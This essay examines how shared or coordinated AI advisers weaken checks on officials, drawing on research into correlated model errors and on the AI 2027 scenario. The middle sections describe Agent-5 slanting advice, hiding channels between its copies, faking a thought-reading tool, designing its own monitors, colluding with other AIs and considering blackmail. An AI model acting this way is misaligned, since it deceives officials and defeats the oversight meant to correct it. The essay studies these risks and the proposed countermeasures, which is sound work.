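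Separately built AI systems can also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a company or group of companies that has one dataset and wants several models that rarely all make the same mistake. Some mistakes come from chance in training, such as the random numbers used at the start, and retraining with different random numbers can fix them. Others come from the data. If a rare group of people happens to be missing from the dataset, every model may misjudge its members in the same way, and training more models on the same data does not help. The only general remedy is more independent data. Officials could therefore consult several separately trained AI advisers that all share a gap in their knowledge. How much today's commercial models overlap in this way would have to be measured.

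### The best case for a single adviser

Independence is worth little if the independent advisers are bad. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time. It beats a panel of three advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time, and narrowly beats a panel of five, but a panel of seven does better. If the AI and two of these weaker advisers decide by majority vote, accuracy falls to 94.4 percent, because the two advisers sometimes outvote the AI when they are both wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

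A sensible official would give more weight to the more accurate adviser, so the harder case is one in which the AI recommends one answer and both weaker advisers disagree. The AI is right 95 percent of the time, or 19 times for every time it is wrong, so its opinion is worth odds of 19 to 1. Each weaker adviser is right 80 percent of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The odds of independent opinions multiply, so two dissenters who agree are worth 16 to 1, and the official should still side with the AI. Statisticians usually add the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 2.94 for the AI and 2.77 for the two dissenters together.

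This is a strong argument for relying on one excellent adviser. Under these assumptions, the two weaker advisers never change the official's decision, even when both disagree with the AI, but they do affect how confident the official should be. The AI's answer has about a 99.7 percent chance of being right if all three agree, and a 54 percent chance if both of the others dissent. In that second case, an official with time would want to investigate further, but one who had to choose at once should follow the AI.

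Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI is lying on this question, and that if it is, its answer is wrong. The AI is right only if it is both honest and correct, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so its log odds fall to about 2.23. The dissenters' log odds are still 2.77, so the official should now side with them, and they are right with a probability of about 63 percent. The official should switch to the dissenters' side once the chance of a lie passes a threshold just under 1 percent.

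The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, which the official considered equally likely before hearing any advice. Each adviser is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and the official knows how reliable that is. The dissenters are honest, and all the advisers' honest mistakes are independent. The calculation also assumes that a lying AI always gives a wrong answer. If it gave a random answer instead, its log odds would be about 2.55, and the dissenters would still outweigh it.

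The dissenters' agreement is much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.3, they would be wrong together 8.8 percent of the time instead of 4 percent, and their combined log odds would fall to about 2.06. The official should then follow the AI's advice, despite suspecting that it might be lying. If the AI has a 5 percent chance of lying, the official should side with the two dissenters only if their error correlation is below about 0.2. So weaker advisers can protect an official from a slightly untrustworthy expert, but only if they don't share many of their mistakes.

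The official is also unlikely to know the chance that the adviser is lying. A long record of accuracy might establish the 95 percent figure, but the chance of a lie could be well above 5 percent on the few questions that affect the adviser's own interests. The higher that chance, the stronger the case for listening to two mediocre but honest dissenters.

### When a better adviser makes everyone worse off

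The analysis so far covers only one official. When several people take advice from the same source, their choices can also affect one another, and the result can be worse for all of them even if the advice is honest.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple hiring market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. They hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently and might have noticed someone the algorithm had undervalued.

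Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than the second choice on the same list. This makes a fresh ranking worth having. Second, a firm must do better when the rival choosing before it has a less accurate ranking and so is more likely to leave good candidates behind. If both conditions hold, then however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people if both kept their evaluators.

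To see why, suppose that one firm uses the algorithm, which is just accurate enough that the other firm would do equally well by adopting it or keeping its own evaluator. If the other firm keeps its evaluator, it would do better if its rival also gave up the algorithm, because the rival would then leave better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better with their own evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will choose it, but both will still be worse off than if they had kept their evaluators. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

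The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, sharing the algorithm reduced the expected quality of the people hired by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, the loss was about 0.2 percent. Sharing also doesn't always cause a loss. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same algorithm as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent evaluator. If the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from it, since a perfect ranking would give them the two best people. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that any harm might be hard to notice, because it requires no sudden failure, only that the firms keep hiring slightly worse people than they could have.

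The theorem applies less directly to government than to hiring, because the Pentagon can still take the right view of a foreign army after the Treasury has taken it. But an agency that funds several research projects, or supports several opposition groups abroad, resembles a committee with two posts to fill, a case Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss. Under their first condition, the committee should fill the second post from a new, independent ranking instead of taking the runner-up from the old one.

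### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the dangers are smaller than most critics think. Brian Hedden is a philosopher at MIT, and Manish Raghavan co-proved the 2021 theorem. Like most of this literature, their paper is mainly about hiring. They consider objections based on exclusion, agency and information.

The best-known objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that anyone it ranks low will be rejected everywhere, whereas different algorithms would give that person more chances. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is the same in either case, so the same number of people will end up without one. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by the first firm may be its runner-up and get the next job. If three candidates compete for two jobs and nothing is known about how they will be ranked,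 each has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan also see no good reason to think that a shared algorithm is generally more likely to shut out a whole race or sex, although it might be in particular circumstances.

Another objection to a single algorithm is that it gives people too little control over their prospects, or too much opportunity to game the system. Hedden and Raghavan find that these considerations can favor either one algorithm or several. Someone who can't beat a single test may benefit from having several to choose from, but it may be easier to game one firm's test than to become a better candidate for all of them.

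Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Its first part is that several independent algorithms have more information between them than one does, so they should find the best candidates more reliably. Its second part is that separate decision-makers try more options. Suppose a town has two restaurants and everyone reads the same reviews. If the better restaurant has a bad first week, everyone goes to the other one, and nobody finds out that it was bad luck. If the town were divided into groups that read only their own members' reviews, at least one group would probably keep going to the better restaurant. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this. They show that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information and always choose what currently looks best are more likely to misidentify the better option than people in separate groups.

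Both parts depend on the shared algorithm being about as good as each of the separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan therefore suggest combining the separate algorithms into an ensemble, which might average their scores for each candidate. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm were somewhat further back. The ensemble did well because every decision used all the available information. In simulations of repeated hiring, it also made far fewer poor choices than the separate algorithms and was about equally good at identifying the best candidates.

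The proposal deals well with honest error, but Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge two difficulties. Someone has to go on producing the separate opinions, which might mean consulting every hiring manager whom the algorithm was supposed to replace. The separate algorithms may also have correlated errors, which would make combining them less useful, as the effective-number formula implies. Officials face a further problem that the paper does not address. Averaging reduces the influence of a single dishonest member of the ensemble, but the members' opinions still have to pass through one system. If that system has aims of its own, the official may never learn that the members disagreed.

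Hedden and Raghavan also expect markets to limit the damage, because a firm profits when it finds good candidates whom everyone else has overlooked. They cite a result that when firms can choose between shared and independent methods, the outcome they reach is at least half as good as the best possible one. A loss of nearly half would still be serious, but Hedden and Raghavan say the loss is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it studies, and leaves other models of monoculture for future work. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by simply choosing the highest-ranked candidate.

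These defences are weaker for advice to governments. A firm has to look further down the list when a rival has already hired the top candidate, so even a shared algorithm leads to some variety in hiring. Two departments that accept the same mistaken assumption about an enemy face no similar pressure to reach different conclusions. Hedden and Raghavan say that where one person's choice does not limit anyone else's options, their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer several algorithms. Officials may also not benefit from getting independent information, and may find it safer to make the same mistake as everyone else.

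### A hundred researchers with one AI

A simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) shows how uniform advice can hold back a whole community even when nobody has to follow it. In the simulation, 100 researchers all searched for the best method for the same problem. A method consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depended on several of the others. In each round, a researcher might copy a more successful neighbour, experiment with one choice, or ask an AI. The AI could advise on only ten of the choices, and it always recommended the settings of whichever researcher was doing best at the time. Researchers accepted a suggestion only if it improved their results.

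The AI reduced the diversity of methods by 25 percent on average. Whether this did any harm depended mostly on the problem. If the ten choices that the AI could advise on had little to do with the other ten, the whole community benefited, especially when researchers did not consult the AI too often. If the two halves were closely connected, the AI brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than it would have been without the AI. The leading researcher's settings worked well with that researcher's other choices but often not with anyone else's. Researchers also could not run experiments in the rounds they spent asking about those settings.

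When the researchers could experiment with 15 of the 20 choices themselves, the AI gave them a substantial advantage at first, but by the time they had all settled on one method, they were often worse off than without it. They had converged too soon on a good method and stopped looking for a better one. Researchers who could experiment with only five choices still benefited slightly at the end, because the AI filled gaps in their knowledge that they could not have filled themselves. So a community with little expertise may gain from advice that would hold back a more capable one.

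Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the AI recommended the settings of a random researcher from the top tenth instead of always recommending the leader's. This helped only when the problem divided neatly in two. In the second, the AI recommended the single change that would most improve each researcher's own method. This helped with many more kinds of problem and often preserved diversity, but they gave this AI perfect knowledge of every researcher's situation and of what each change would achieve. They also warn that personalised advice might reinforce people's existing opinions. They could not test this in their model because its imaginary researchers have no opinions.

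Bad advice from the AI is easier to detect in the simulation than it would be in government. The simulation's researchers find out immediately whether a suggestion works, so they lose only one round to a bad one. An official who takes bad advice about a rival's intentions may not discover the mistake for years.

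## How one coordinated adviser removes the checks in AI 2027

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials take advice about a rival's intentions from Agent-5, an AI system that also controls most of the ways they might find out it was wrong. It gains this position between November 2027 and mid-2028, mainly by being useful. It never openly seizes power, and several of the steps that give it control would look like good management if it were honest.

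### How Agent-5 becomes everyone's adviser

OpenBrain first uses Agent-5 inside the company, where it reads the staff's emails and messages and soon plays office politics better than any group of humans. Senior officials get access in December, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day by video, where it appears as a charismatic avatar. To these users, the prospect of losing Agent-5 feels like having to work without a laptop and losing a best friend. Even officials who keep their human advisers have less time to consult them.

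Within a few months, the copies of Agent-5 collectively know everything important that is happening in OpenBrain and the government. To protect classified work, officials use small clusters of copies that run on extra-secure machines and are specially trained to keep secrets. But Agent-5 has built hidden loopholes into this arrangement, so a copy that learns something important can pass it to the others. Franklin Roosevelt could test his aides because he heard from people they didn't know about. The officials in AI 2027 have no similar way to test Agent-5, which can compare what all of them say.

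Agent-5 then begins to slant its advice. It seems to play down arguments for actions against its interests. A few critics notice but can't prove it, because every adviser has to leave some arguments out. Agent-5 also brokers favours. "I've heard from Senator X that she's interested in such-and-such," it tells an official, and suggests that she might support their agenda if they worked with her. Congressional staff often do the same, and a good broker helps both sides, but Agent-5 is also talking to the senator, so she and the official both rely on it to tell them what the other wants. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail a stubborn official, but only if it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

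Agent-5 also shapes the evidence that people use to judge it. It knows what would make the Oversight Committee stop the project, and makes sure the committee never sees it. It supplies reassuring evidence instead, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The monitoring system is also unreliable, because Agent-5 designed much of it. A 2028 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, does correctly show that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests, but it does not address what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative.

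Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. People call them Luddites if they object on principle and dinosaurs if they refuse for other reasons. They lose out to rivals who use it, so nobody has to silence them. Each official has a good reason to adopt the better adviser, even if the government would be safer with some holdouts. This is much like the firms that each choose a shared hiring algorithm and end up with worse staff.

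A much wider group in government, the military, business and the media can choose from a growing range of software and small AIs that Agent-5 also designed. AI 2027 does not say that any of these products mislead their users, but someone who used one for a second opinion would still be relying on Agent-5's work.

By the end of 2027, politics has become friendlier and less partisan. People in the story welcome this, and it might be a real improvement. But politics would probably change in the same way if a single adviser were settling officials' disagreements before they met.

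### One claim about Chinese weapons, checked four times

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new weapons, including hypersonic missiles and AI support for a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist them within a few months, and commanders put aside their discomfort at letting machines act without human approval. AI 2027 does not say how much of the warning is true at this point. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument about the United States. By 2029 both countries have many new weapons, so anyone looking back would find that the warning had come true.

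To take an example that is not in the scenario, suppose a deputy secretary of state hears this warning from her own copy of Agent-5 and decides to check it. She asks a senator, a general and a contact at an intelligence agency. They all say it is correct, but they all got that view from Agent-5.

Before hearing any advice, she thought the claim as likely to be true as false. If an honest adviser would confirm a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time, one confirmation makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 80 percent. Four independent confirmations would make the odds 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent. But she has heard one judgement four times, so the claim still has a one-in-five chance of being false, even though she is almost certain of it.

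That result assumes Agent-5 is honest. If there is a 20 percent chance that it would confirm the claim regardless of the facts, because an arms build-up suits it, the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 70 percent. If it were certain to confirm the claim whether or not it was true, the four answers would give her no evidence about it.

If the senator, the general and the agency all described the same satellite photograph in the same words, a careful official might suspect a single source. Ordinary copies of one model could easily reveal their common source this way. A coordinated adviser like Agent-5 can avoid this by giving each listener a different reason. The senator might have heard about an odd item in a Chinese budget, the general about a missile test, and the agency about large orders for a rare alloy. The official would then become more confident, because different reasons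 for the same conclusion are usually a good sign that people reached it separately. Agent-5 could even arrange a small disagreement, with the general expecting the weapons in six months and the agency in nine.

Agent-5 could also mislead her about how similar her advisers' opinions usually are. Suppose her records show an error correlation of 0.3 among the four on routine questions. By the earlier formula, they are equivalent to about 2.1 independent advisers. Agent-5 can let its copies differ on routine questions at no disadvantage to itself. When it needs them to agree about the weapons, they are equivalent to one adviser, and she could not have predicted this from her records.

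### What separate questioning would reveal

A second adviser can catch the first adviser's mistakes, expose its interests, suggest new options or bring in facts from a separate source. If the second adviser is a copy of the first, how much of this it can still do depends on the copies' goals and whether they can communicate.

| | Honest copies with shared errors | Misaligned copies that cannot communicate | Coordinated collective with its own aims |
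|---|---|---|---|
| Catching mistakes | Catches one copy's slips, but not errors from training | Catches slips that the copies have no reason to hide | Catches only what the collective is willing to correct |
| Exposing interests | No private aim to expose | Possible, because detailed lies may conflict | Very unlikely |
| Suggesting options | Some variety, within one model's habits | Options that threaten the shared aims may be missing from every list | The collective decides what each official considers |
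| Bringing in separate facts | Works if the copies have read different files | Works in part, as each copy may withhold something | The copies pool their facts and decide who hears them |
| Separate questioning | Shows where the copies are guessing | Can reveal contradictions | Reveals little while the copies can communicate |

Consulting several honest copies can still help the deputy secretary. If the general's copy has read radar data and the agency's has read trade records, asking both will give her more facts. She can also ask ten copies the same question. If their answers vary widely, they are probably guessing, but if they all agree, they may know the answer or share an error, and she can't find out which by asking the same model more questions.

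Misaligned copies don't need to communicate to exaggerate in the same direction. If they all favour an arms build-up, each may overstate the threat on its own. But if they falsely claim that there is a missile factory, questions about where it is and who saw it may expose the lie, as detailed questions do with Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. In that ending, many copies also have to make up new lies to keep the old deception going once they are cut off from one another. The safety team uses these new lies to train a lie detector, though the companies had ignored earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms. In a government, however, a copy can easily avoid giving details by saying they are classified.

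A coordinated collective can agree on the details of a story, such as the factory's location and the witness's name, before anyone asks. Investigators would first have to cut the link between the copies, then question versions saved before the copies agreed on the story. In AI 2027, officials believe Agent-5's secure clusters have already cut that link. Even without a hidden channel, a copy could learn the story from reports other copies wrote, so investigators would also have to control which documents each copy sees.

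### Officials who want opposite things

Many officials in Washington want their rivals to fail, since the Army and Navy compete for money and the two parties compete for seats. If each copy of the AI really served its own official, the copies would attack one another's arguments, and officials might get much of the benefit of multiple advocacy from a single model. Honest copies with opposite instructions could argue against one another fairly well, though they would all miss the same errors.

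Agent-5's copies put the collective first. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat Agent-4's copies as a single actor because the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer factions. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, although the collective tries to preserve itself. Agent-5's copies work together even more closely. They could argue hard over a submarine contract that makes no difference to the collective, then all hold back criticism of a proposal to give Agent-5 more authority. The officials they advise would see plenty of argument and have little reason to suspect anything.

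This would still be risky for Agent-5. Every budget fight has a loser, who has a motive to ask whether the adviser really tried. The remark about Senator X also shows whoever hears it that Agent-5 passes on what people tell it. An official could test this by telling it something false and distinctive, then waiting to hear it from someone else. Agent-5 would probably recognise such a trap, but it would have to recognise every one to avoid being caught. Nobody in the story tries this, which is hard to believe because officials' careers depend on knowing who talks to whom.

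In the slowdown ending, every member of the Oversight Committee, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all the members' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others. When the 2028 election approaches, members who support different candidates can't get campaign advice in secret, and the committee ends up giving both parties equal access. The same rule would make it harder for Agent-5 to tell different officials different things. But officials who talked to it for hours a day would produce far more text than their colleagues could read, and those colleagues would be tempted to ask Agent-5 for a summary.

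### Staff with their own sources

At the end of 2027 in the scenario, the American government still has human analysts, diplomats and informants. AI 2027 mentions close to a million people who process and analyse intelligence. One of them might know that there is no missile factory where Agent-5 says there is. AI 2027 also says that some people are still better than Agent-5 at niche skills for a short period in 2028.

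These people might remain useful for longer than they do in the story. In late 2026, the Defense Department is slow to adopt OpenBrain's models because of bureaucracy and its purchasing rules. About a year later, military leaders are among those with direct access to Agent-5, and most people with that access use it for hours a day. If a real government took ten years to make the same change, its own experts would have much longer to notice that something was wrong.

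Even so, having the right expert is not enough, as the Energy Department's dissent about Iraq's aluminium tubes showed. An official who relies on Agent-5 to summarise the day's reports might never see such a dissent. Agent-5's military proposals in 2028 also include using Agent-5 itself for intelligence analysis, because it can pay more attention to each piece of data than human staff can. That might be true, and the offer would be tempting, but the government would lose its separate reading of the raw evidence if it let its human analysts go.

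### Persuasion no better than a lobbyist's

In AI 2027, Agent-5 is better at persuasion than any human, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the events would make just as much sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Its advantage is that it gives better and faster advice than any other lobbyist could. Many important people also already believe that it is trustworthy, and they have other things to worry about, such as China and the next election.

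This is plausible for the early steps. The Oversight Committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and the President wants to beat China, so neither needs much persuading. The later steps are harder, because Agent-5 has to advise hundreds of rivals for months without any of them catching it in a contradiction. Even a very charming human lobbyist could not do that, so the story still depends on some kind of superhuman ability.

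*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that it will be in users' interests to trust the AI, unlike the salesman people imagine. The main question is therefore whether users notice when something is off. A commenter objected that leaders already rely on technical advisers who are often mildly misaligned, because they exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. These advisers, the commenter said, have a fair amount of influence without being extremely persuasive.

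The post's author replied that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that leaders still did nearly all the important thinking about whether an adviser was right and what the adviser's incentives were. An AI that summarises leaders' documents and conversations would take over part of that thinking. The reply fits *AI 2027* well. A general who exaggerates the value of bombers does limited harm when an admiral is there to object, but much more if the admiral relies on the same adviser.

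### Why officials have no other AI to ask

An AI from another company could serve as a check, but in AI 2027 OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. That gap matters much more once AI is doing the research. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress in its methods every week. At that rate, a three-month lag amounts to about 13 years of work at the earlier pace, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect progress to run into limits. The trailing American companies see what is happening by July 2027 and press for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

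OpenBrain's older models can't provide an independent second opinion on Agent-5's work. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to judge it, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 is also cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so it is hard to justify paying more for a worse answer. The company could in theory use its new methods to make a cheaper, smarter version of Agent-3. But Agent-3 doesn't understand those methods well enough to do the work, and a version built by Agent-4 or Agent-5 couldn't be trusted as an independent check. DeepCent's AI is strong enough to see what Agent-5 is doing, but it is Chinese and misaligned, and it later makes a deal with Agent-5.

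Several critics think this part of the story is too convenient. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen quotes Scott Alexander's explanation that progress will be so fast that "even a small calendar lead" produces a big gap in abilities. Gatlen asks why, if so, DeepCent is a fairly close competitor while other American companies barely appear. Gatlen expects released models, research papers and staff who change jobs to keep the American companies close together, and thinks some of these companies have too much political influence for the government to back a single winner.

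In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the blogger complains that the story erases all of the leading company's competitors. A commenter replied that the slowdown ending does account for them, because the government effectively shuts down the five trailing American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Gyges was not persuaded, because this is exactly what a leading company would want.

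The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a closer race. Several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, so the scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 is honest and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's reasoning.

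The human experts find the results ambiguous but conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In this version, a rival of nearly equal ability gives officials enough evidence to act, though not enough to be certain. The rival helps only because Elara-3 is trustworthy, and the scenario's author admits to being more optimistic than the rest of the team about how easily a company could make an AI trustworthy.

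### Buterin's second AI

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a more direct remedy in *My response to AI 2027*, which is to give people an AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. He thinks the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. With their own AI, someone listening to a superintelligent persuader would have a slightly weaker analyst on their side. Buterin cites as an early example a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for false rumours and suspicious links. The scenario moves too fast for everyone to adopt such tools, but he thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the main decisions. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

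Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. No other company has a system that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as Agent-5, and American leaders would be right not to trust an analyst built by DeepCent. Kokotajlo also imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, though the published race ending doesn't show this. A university or small company might discover how to build a loyal AI that year, but by then Agent-5 could be using regulation and distractions to hold that group back.

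These replies work better as a defense of the story than as a rebuttal of the proposal. If there is no loyal AI and no close competitor, officials have nobody else to ask. Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making one would set a company back by more than three months. His co-author Eli Lifland thinks finding a way to test an AI's aims matters more than building a loyal one. Agent-5 would have to keep people from finding such a test, perhaps for a long time.

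Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thinks that being six months behind would be fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. This is somewhat reassuring about factories and weapons but less so about advice, since a president may have only weeks to decide on an arms build-up. But checking advice is easier than giving it. An AI checking Agent-5's advice doesn't need a better military strategy if it can show that the satellite photographs don't match Agent-5's claim, though it would need to get the photographs from another source.

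Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, doubts that anyone would build the defences in time. He asks why no AI was ready to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots.

Davidson also suggests using human experts to detect what an AI is omitting. The company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could easily explain such gaps away. If outside experts listed the ten best reforms for OpenAI's corporate governance, he says, the company might well be pursuing none of them, yet people would not agree that this proved bad faith. Lukas Finnveden answers that OpenBrain's staff would have much more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo concedes the point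 for a company whose whole staff distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trust it. Government officials could likewise compare Agent-5's options with a list that people had drawn up without its help, but officials who trust it would have little reason to do so.

The AI researcher Abram Demski argues that Buterin's plan needs a world with many more independent AIs. In the scenario, AIs would have to create all the defensive tools, and the best AIs are allied with each other, so they could fail to produce a crucial tool or produce a poor one. Demski isn't sure that even hundreds of leading companies would provide enough independent AIs, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

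## How alike the mistakes of different companies' models are

Abram Demski's doubt about hundreds of similar companies concerns AIs that don't exist yet. Researchers can look for the same problem in existing models by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Most researchers have used multiple-choice tests, which a computer can mark and which make it clear whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

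### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same tests. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. A leaderboard run by the software company Hugging Face had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of which offered ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

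A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair picked the same one 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the random rate would be 13 percent, and the average was 42 percent. Almost every pair on both leaderboards exceeded the random rate.

The 60 percent covers only the questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happened, so it isn't an error correlation and can't go into the formula for the effective number of advisers. It still matters to an official, because two advisers who give the same wrong answer seem to confirm each other, whereas different answers would show that at least one of them was wrong. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also give the same answer more than a third of the time, since some wrong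 answers are more tempting than others.

Sharing a maker made little difference. The mistakes of two models from one company matched about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions, than those of otherwise similar models from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the maker did. The mistakes of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than those of an average pair. So an official who bought the best model from each of two companies would be choosing from the models whose mistakes match most.

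The tests may explain part of this. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong probably include a larger share of trick questions and of questions whose official answer is wrong. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will count as sharing an error.

Google's text-unicorn model and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. An official who consulted both because they came from rival companies would have learned almost nothing from the second.

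Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. Here they calculated the correlation between two models' errors, which averaged about 0.65. At that level, any number of models would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation may be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the human ratings as correct, so any oddity in a human rating would count as a mistake by both models.

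### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this, called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time. Both would be wrong 4 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases they would pick the same wrong option, which adds 1.3 points. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The full version also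 uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that two nearly undecided models that lean towards different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects.

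Similar mistakes also make one model a poor judge of another. In one experiment, nine models marked written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a larger Meta model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Meta model 51 percent.

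Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers as the marking key overrated weaker models, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated better models too, since their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken. Officials who had one company's AI check another's advice would run both risks. The second is worse for them, because a correct warning from the better model would be marked as a mistake.

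A model that makes different mistakes can be useful even if it is weaker. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones and found that the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training.

### Forecasts of real events

Unlike exam questions, which have settled answers, officials' questions are usually about what will happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that collects people's forecasts of events and later records what happened. Each model received the question and some background and gave a probability. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so a model that gave 70 percent to something that didn't happen had an error of 0.7.

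The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with those of each of the other two, for an average of 0.77. Some of the events had happened before the models were trained, so their training data might have included the answers. Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, and the average correlation barely changed.

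By the earlier formula, three advisers with an error correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Averaging their forecasts would reduce the squared error by about 15 percent, compared with two thirds for three independent forecasts.

Part of this correlation comes from the way Spiro measured it. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give every question a probability near 50 percent, with small unrelated variations. Both would have an error of about −0.5 whenever an event happens and about 0.5 whenever it doesn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated although they share no false belief. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same 568 questions. The figure of 1.2 is a fair estimate of how much an official would gain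 by averaging these forecasts, but a less reliable guide to how alike the models' thinking is.

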